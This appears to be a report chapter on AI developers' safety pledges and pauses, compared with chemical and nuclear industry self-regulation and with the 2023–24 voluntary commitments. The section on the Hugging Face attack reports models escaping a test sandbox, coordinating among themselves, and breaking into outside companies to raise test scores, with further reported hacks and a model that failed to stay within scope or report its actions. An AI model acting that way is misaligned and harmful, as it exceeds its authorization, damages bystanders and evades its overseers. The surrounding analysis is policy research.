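Anthropic was known for holding back releases before it had a policy on them. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, chose to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. He wanted to avoid setting off a race, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine in 2024 that he suspected the decision had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut."

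Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the safety levels of American biological laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, explains the two levels that mattered first. An ASL-2 model can give instructions for biological weapons, but they are unreliable or no more detailed than what a web search would find. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use such a weapon. Anthropic promised to have the safeguards for each level ready in time, and to pause training more powerful models if it did not. Amodei hoped the policy would push competitors to make similar promises and eventually lead to binding rules.

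The policy had a small test in February 2025, when members of the safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful because of the market pressure. Chief executives rarely describe how competition affected a specific safety decision.

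Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge to pause. Anthropic now commits to delaying development or release only if it has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe. The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue convincingly that the risk is under control or no longer has a significant lead. It replaced the pledge with promises to publish regular risk reports and a plan for its safety work.

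Anthropic gave competition as a main reason. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it would not help anyone for the company to stop training while its competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that tests had become too uncertain to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

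Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy closely follows the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. When rivals are three months behind, the policy calls for a delay of at most about three months, however dangerous the AI model is. Anthropic can then proceed even if the danger would take a year to fix.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the change understandable but worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Amodei still maintains part of the promise, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would discover this or why he would then act on it.

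Anthropic's defenders can argue that a company under pressure would have broken the old pledge, and that an honest statement of its limits is more useful to governments than a promise it cannot keep. But a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic dropped its pledge because pausing would have hurt it.

### The attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without their usual safety guardrails. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models used a software flaw to escape the sandbox and reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown server flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI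 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they also entered the systems of a second company, Modal Labs, and that they were trying to score higher on the test, though nobody had told them to break into other companies' systems.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the attack. The models coordinated it by exchanging messages. One asked another to wait for confirmation before acting, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An OpenAI engineer told a security conference in August that it was the second time the company's models had broken out, and that staff did not notice until Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

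The ignored emails suggest that haste contributed to the attack, but similar accidents happened elsewhere for other reasons. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked one company, and both developers blamed an error by the same testing contractor, Irregular. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

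In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it improved isolation and monitoring, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. It announced the pause in August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

On 20 September another model, a research model, exploited a configuration error and reached a chatbot on the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI used its own AI agents to look for ways out of its test environments. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside. Training resumed on 1 October without any internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives the 20 September date. A Reuters report carried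 by NDTV, *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, gives 2 September, but the later date fits the 11-day pause reported in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

On 28 September, a week after that breakout, OpenAI also dropped a product, GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model had not been good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released a different successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) notes that this was OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, and that the company widened its monitoring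 as a result.

In its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost." The company also says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers work to comparable standards. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost and had a reason to stress it, since the statement argues for shared standards.

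These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop even when its rivals do not. But they came after security failures, and OpenAI could hardly have continued without closing the routes its models had used. Stopping after an accident is different from testing longer before one happens. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the choice in the race models, because the company had a finished product and gave up the sales.

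### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from February to June 2026. Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The delay began the same month Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, so the weaker written promise did not immediately lead to less restraint. In an October post on X, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

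Amodei announced a second delay on 30 November, in an essay that also called for laws to slow AI development. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work was not far enough along. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that Anthropic meanwhile moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

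The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though work on safety and security is exempt. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Reuters inferred from the difference that Anthropic is under competitive pressure, but Amodei presented the shorter period as an experiment that the company might extend.

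Tech Trenches, a technology blog, doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when training begins. Anthropic itself decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. It had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, as a risk to the business. The blog concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. But the company had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

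Some of this criticism is too strong. Reuters reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, which affects products. Anthropic could also lose real time. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that speed, six weeks bring about as much progress as twelve did in 2025. Smaller-scale research continues, though, and Amodei acknowledged in a footnote that it will recover some of the lost progress, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. The complaint about verification holds, because a rival deciding whether to slow down too would have to trust Anthropic's dates.

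### Whether customers punish unsafe products

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sees little need for developers to wait for one another. In a post of 15 September 2026, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, he argued that developers have a strong incentive to make their models follow users' intentions, because people will not want AI agents that fail to do what they ask, and developers that neglect this will fall behind. He cited liability as a second incentive. He gave the example of Meta, which had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly argued that the market would hold companies accountable.

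OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market supports his view. An agent that goes beyond its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold it. The company had advertised GPT-6 Astra as the model best aligned with human intentions, which suggests that it expected customers to care about alignment.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the argument much less well. Hugging Face was hurt as a bystander, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing directly.

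## Self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

Companies sometimes have a reason to make their least safe competitors improve, even if customers overlook harm to strangers, because a disaster at one company can turn the public and the government against the whole industry. Chemical companies adopted a joint code of conduct after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. American electricity companies set up a joint inspectorate after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Both are cases of industry self-regulation, in which companies hold one another to standards beyond those the law requires. Economists have found no sign that the chemical code reduced its members' pollution. The nuclear inspectorate has a much better reputation, though its effect is hard to separate from that of stricter government regulation.

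### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The 1984 leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian companies launched the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade association, adopted it in 1989. The business scholars King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

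All of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

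Economists who doubted such programmes expected two problems: dirty companies might join to hide among clean ones (adverse selection), and members might sign the code and then make little effort (moral hazard). Other scholars thought a programme could work without penalties, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, companies would come to share new values, and members would teach each other cheaper ways to reduce waste.

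### Members' pollution and accidents

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a register of chemical emissions that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme's membership grew from 130 to 160 companies after it began, and member companies owned about a third of the plants.

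To account for differences in toxicity, King and Lenox divided the emissions of each chemical by the size of spill that requires emergency action. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound limit therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of one with a 5,000-pound limit. They then estimated what a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year. Each plant's score was the difference between this estimate and its actual emissions.

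Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members, as adverse selection would predict. Large companies and well-known ones also joined more often. After the programme began, members improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a second model, which removed all lasting differences between companies and so relied on the few that had joined or left. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members, possibly because the programme drew the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it.

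The comparison has a weakness, because companies that struggled to reduce pollution may have joined to get help, and they would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) addressed this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An earlier draft explains the method with the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work. Joining also brings in Dow's Louisiana plant, for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution. Comparing plants like it with similar plants outside the programme therefore gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

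On this comparison, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all plants was falling by an average of 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of progress. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the owner's other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested that assumption statistically, but it remains the easiest part of the study to question because companies do share technology between plants.

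The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both methods point to fewer accidents.

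An explosion injures a company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on neighbours. This probably explains why the same code could work for accidents and fail for pollution. It also fits the race models, in which firms take more care when they would suffer the damage from a disaster themselves. But the benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

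### Outside certification

The association first tried peer review. From 1996, people from other companies looked at how each member managed the programme, but they did not audit it or report violations. In 1992, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group had telephoned 192 plants with nine questions about policies that members were supposed to disclose. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered all nine. Li and colleagues report that when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information.

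In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. The industry was already citing its reforms in autumn 2002 in reply to Lenox's research, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes combine outside pressure with impartial checks. He also noted that, according to a government report, his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

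Later studies do not show that certification had this effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. This may be because auditors certified management practices, so a company with a well-run system could pass without changing its emissions. Outside certification has a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Li and colleagues cite studies in which factories reduced their pollution after being certified under it.

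Government-run voluntary programmes have also had mixed results. In 1991 the EPA invited companies to join its 33/50 programme, named after its targets for cutting toxic emissions by 33% and then 50%. Several studies concluded that the programme reduced emissions, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that taking part was not associated with the decline.

### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. That December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, quote the head of Detroit Edison telling other chief executives, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Electricity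 companies can burn coal or gas instead of uranium, so voters and governments could close every nuclear plant after one more accident. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation."

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in detail as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time of its report, 26 companies operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 studied the plant's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks on site. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that inspection only. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined maintenance, training and how staff dealt with mistakes. INPO discouraged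 checklists because it did not want plants to tick boxes. It also matched the industry's salaries, which government agencies usually cannot do.

INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president took the chief executives into a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant the plant would shut down, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a dinner for all conference attendees, INPO named only the plants with a 1. Executives sometimes lent their own staff to a struggling company because they knew that an accident there would hurt their companies too.

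Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's jointly owned insurer, could see the grades and charged well-rated plants less. It also expected its customers to belong to INPO. No company had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have had to show that its oversight was equally good, and would probably have lost its cover.

INPO kept its grades from the public but told the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about serious problems. From 1984 its inspectors repeatedly warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. The company did not do enough, and INPO's concerns led the NRC to order a shutdown. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Besides the embarrassment INPO could cause, companies faced the threat of closure by the NRC, which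 Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet," according to King and Lenox.

### How much safer INPO made the plants

American nuclear power became more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and it has not had as serious an accident since. Taylor and Wolak measure reliability by capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of what it would produce running at full power all year. The average for American plants rose from less than 50% in the early 1970s to almost 91% in 2010. A higher capacity factor is only indirect evidence of safety. A plant that seldom breaks down has fewer emergencies, but a manager can also raise output by postponing a repair. The National Commission reports more direct evidence, including far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s.

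How much of this INPO caused is uncertain. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in the intensity of federal safety regulation. State regulators also became less willing to let utilities recover their operating costs from customers. Both changes coincided with INPO's first years. Every utility joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members as they could in chemicals. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model cannot fully replace that comparison. The best evidence may be cases such as Peach Bottom, where INPO found a danger and kept up the pressure until the managers left, although it was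 the NRC that ordered the shutdown.

Critics worry that INPO makes the regulator less diligent. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether inspectors paid by the industry can be impartial. The concern is still relevant because the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO was effective because the NRC backed it, a weaker NRC would make INPO less effective.

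In a cautionary case from American finance, the Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme in 2004. It ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices, and the commission's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed."

### How far the conditions hold for AI

The two programmes differed in most of the ways that matter for AI:

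| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | 26 companies |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 | Visiting teams, mostly industry staff, every two years |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused when King and Lenox wrote | Dearer insurance, and a regulator that could close a plant |
| Shared reputation | Strong, but mainly a matter of public image | Strong enough to threaten every plant |
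| Competition between members | Ordinary commercial rivalry | Limited, because governments regulated revenues |

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, and conclude that voluntary initiatives can help govern frontier AI by drawing on the companies' expertise. They chose two industries in which voluntary bodies had been key to improving safety, so their comparison can explain how a good scheme works, but we need to add the chemical industry to see how one fails.

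AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC, which must license a reactor before it can run, but the US government has intervened. Lawfare reports that after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. A regulator that acts so unpredictably may frighten companies, but it gives an industry body no clear standard to enforce.

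Another article in Lawfare proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes binding rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also proposed an industry-funded standards body. Such a body would have the power to punish companies that break its rules, which Responsible Care did not have. Government approval of the rules could also reduce the antitrust risk, which has affected car makers' agreements on emissions as well.

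Insurance could provide another sanction. The newsletter writer Reddy cites the Price-Anderson Act, which makes every nuclear operator pay towards the damage from a major accident at any plant. A similar rule for AI would give each developer a financial reason to watch its rivals. But it would also let a careless developer pass part of the cost of its accidents to the others, so it would need premiums that rise with risk, as they do in nuclear power.

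Peer inspection would be harder to copy. INPO's inspectors could walk around another company's plant because most plants used one of a few known designs. The National Commission doubted that oil companies would open their rigs to competitors, since they use more varied technology and want to protect it. AI developers have even more to protect, because a visiting engineer from a rival might learn training methods worth billions of dollars. Embedded evaluators who work for none of the developers would avoid this problem, but they would still need something to measure. Because the law made every chemical plant report its emissions, King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was failing, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no comparable public record of how much danger each company creates.

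Whether AI developers are hostages of each other depends on how the public and governments would respond to a disaster. Taylor and Wolak contrast nuclear power with banking. Banks did not police one another before 2008, partly because people thought the economy could not do without them, which limited the damage to the industry. AI may be becoming more like banking as more businesses depend on it. The attack on Hugging Face did not stop OpenAI's rivals from releasing models, but a much worse accident might produce a different response. Even when firms strongly share a reputation, King and Lenox point out, the industry can protect it through public relations without fixing the underlying problem.

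AI differs most from nuclear power in how much developers compete. For most of INPO's history, a utility that cut safety could not win a rival's customers, and regulated revenues limited what it could earn by taking risks. Neither restraint applies to AI developers. Electricity markets have since become more competitive, and Bier, Joosten and colleagues studied how that could affect nuclear safety in work for the NRC. Capacity factors kept rising and no major accident followed, so an established, strong inspectorate may survive more competition, though this is weaker evidence that fierce competitors would create one.

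The small number of frontier developers makes an agreement easier only as long as newcomers join it. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Start-ups that have never run a reactor see the burden of INPO's oversight but have not yet had the benefits. In AI, according to Lawfare, every major American developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. Chinese developers of open-weight models have even less reason to accept rules written by their American rivals.

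## The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024

AI developers made their first joint promises at the request of governments, before any accident comparable to those in the chemical and nuclear industries. Companies in those industries agreed on common standards after disasters had turned the public against them. The Biden administration obtained eight promises from AI developers in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments obtained a second set in May 2024. The governments brokered and endorsed both sets, which were voluntary and carried no penalties.

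### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree* (2023) described them as safety rules brokered by the administration. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that officials had consulted other governments, including those of Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and were preparing an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The companies therefore signed knowing that binding rules might follow. They said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

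Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the White House commitments in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The original July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not apply to a model that merely matched GPT-4, even if the company was still catching up with OpenAI. The White House changed the scope in the September text to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

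*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored all 16 companies. The table lists the eight promises, with the average score for each and what an outsider can check.

| Promise | Average score | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, using staff and outside experts (red-teaming) | 35% | What the company publishes about its tests |
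| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% | Membership of a forum, but not what members share |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | Very little, since details could help thieves |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Whether a reward scheme exists and covers AI |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Whether the output carries a mark |
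| Report each model's capabilities, limits and proper uses | 64% | The reports themselves |
| Research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 55% | Published research, but not whether it is enough |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | Announced projects, but not whether they are enough |

Only the promise about reporting required the companies to publish anything. The White House set up no way to monitor the other seven, and its three-page document did not define what would count as keeping them. The seventh promise, for example, included "protecting children", which could mean blocking abusive images or limiting young children's use of chatbots.

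### What the companies could show

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people awarding points at random at the same overall rate would have agreed about half the time, so many of the judgments were open to dispute. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the promises' vague wording.

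| Signed in | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Palantir has full marks for protecting model weights in the study's table of scores but none in its text. Removing those marks lowers the average for that promise from 23% to 17% and Palantir's own score to 37%. The 92% for marking AI-generated content is also misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%, still the best result for any promise.

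Companies did best where keeping the promise also served their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had given a government unpublished information, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. They were also the only companies to show that they had tested for every danger on the White House list. The race models predict this pattern, since a firm under pressure would first cut work that costs money and brings in no customers.

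A score of 50% means that a company published proof that it met half the indicators. It may have done more in private, and companies sometimes had good reason for secrecy, especially about how they protect model weights. But for each indicator on weight security, at least one company published proof, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. The researchers did reject some of the companies' claims. They did not count Meta's published documents about its models as information sharing, and they denied Salesforce a point because its reward scheme for reporting flaws did not clearly cover AI.

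Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success, require a public report, perhaps after six months, and fit each company's role in the industry. Asking Salesforce to guard model weights as OpenAI does, for example, makes little sense if Salesforce mostly uses other companies' models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to create or join a body for developing safety standards and exchanging information. Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies earned the six highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten. Forum membership earned a point for sharing information on risks, but that was only one of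 30 indicators and explains about three percentage points of the gap. The rest may exist because large companies with big safety teams have more to publish.

The members signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum began. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions.
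- Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models, and members can share who is behind them and how they work.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had exchanged all three kinds and had used them to make their models safer. It gave no numbers or examples that an outsider could check. It planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and it said its procedures protected trade secrets and complied with antitrust law.

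The Forum's other work is mostly guidance and research. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026, on subjects such as danger thresholds, outside assessments and security for AI agents. Through a partner, the AI Safety Fund, the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research, including a test of models' abilities in virology, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Anthropic alone spent almost 900 times that amount on computing and infrastructure in six months.

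A company gives up little by sharing a jailbreak, and every member gains when the others fix the same flaw. Agreeing to release a model later would be a much larger sacrifice, and nothing in the Forum's published work commits members to that. The Forum is therefore good evidence that fierce competitors can cooperate on safety, but only where cooperation does not affect who releases first.

### From Seoul to Paris

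Later in 2023, the British government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described nine practices for developers, including six that many leading companies had promised the White House in July. One of the additions, "responsible capability scaling", resembles Anthropic's original policy of setting danger thresholds and being ready to pause.

At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

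The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, whereas the White House list was almost entirely American. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

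AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the Seoul commitments, which repeat the White House promises almost point by point. The main new promise was that each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risks below those thresholds.

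The text also gave companies considerable freedom. Each set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive details if publishing them would do more harm than good. But the thresholds had to be clear enough to assess whether a model had crossed them.

Nine days after the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to keep every part of the promise. The test was strict, since a company could publish a framework on time and still fail by leaving out one required element. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025, but some signatories still had not done so in 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Life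 Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

### How the frameworks differ

Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern. A hypothetical developer might decide that if a model helps beginners complete half the steps of making a dangerous virus, its filters must block 99% of requests for such help before release. The first number measures the danger and the second measures the safeguard. If the filters block only 90%, the developer delays the release. The developer should also show, with a separate calculation, why 99% is enough.

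Few developers are that specific. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes discussions in which participants said that risk is hard to estimate because AI systems change quickly and there have been few accidents to learn from. Many developers instead set thresholds for capabilities, which they can test directly. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing risk thresholds for it.

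*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. The gap between the median and this hypothetical company's score was largest in governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them, where the scores were 20% and 75%.

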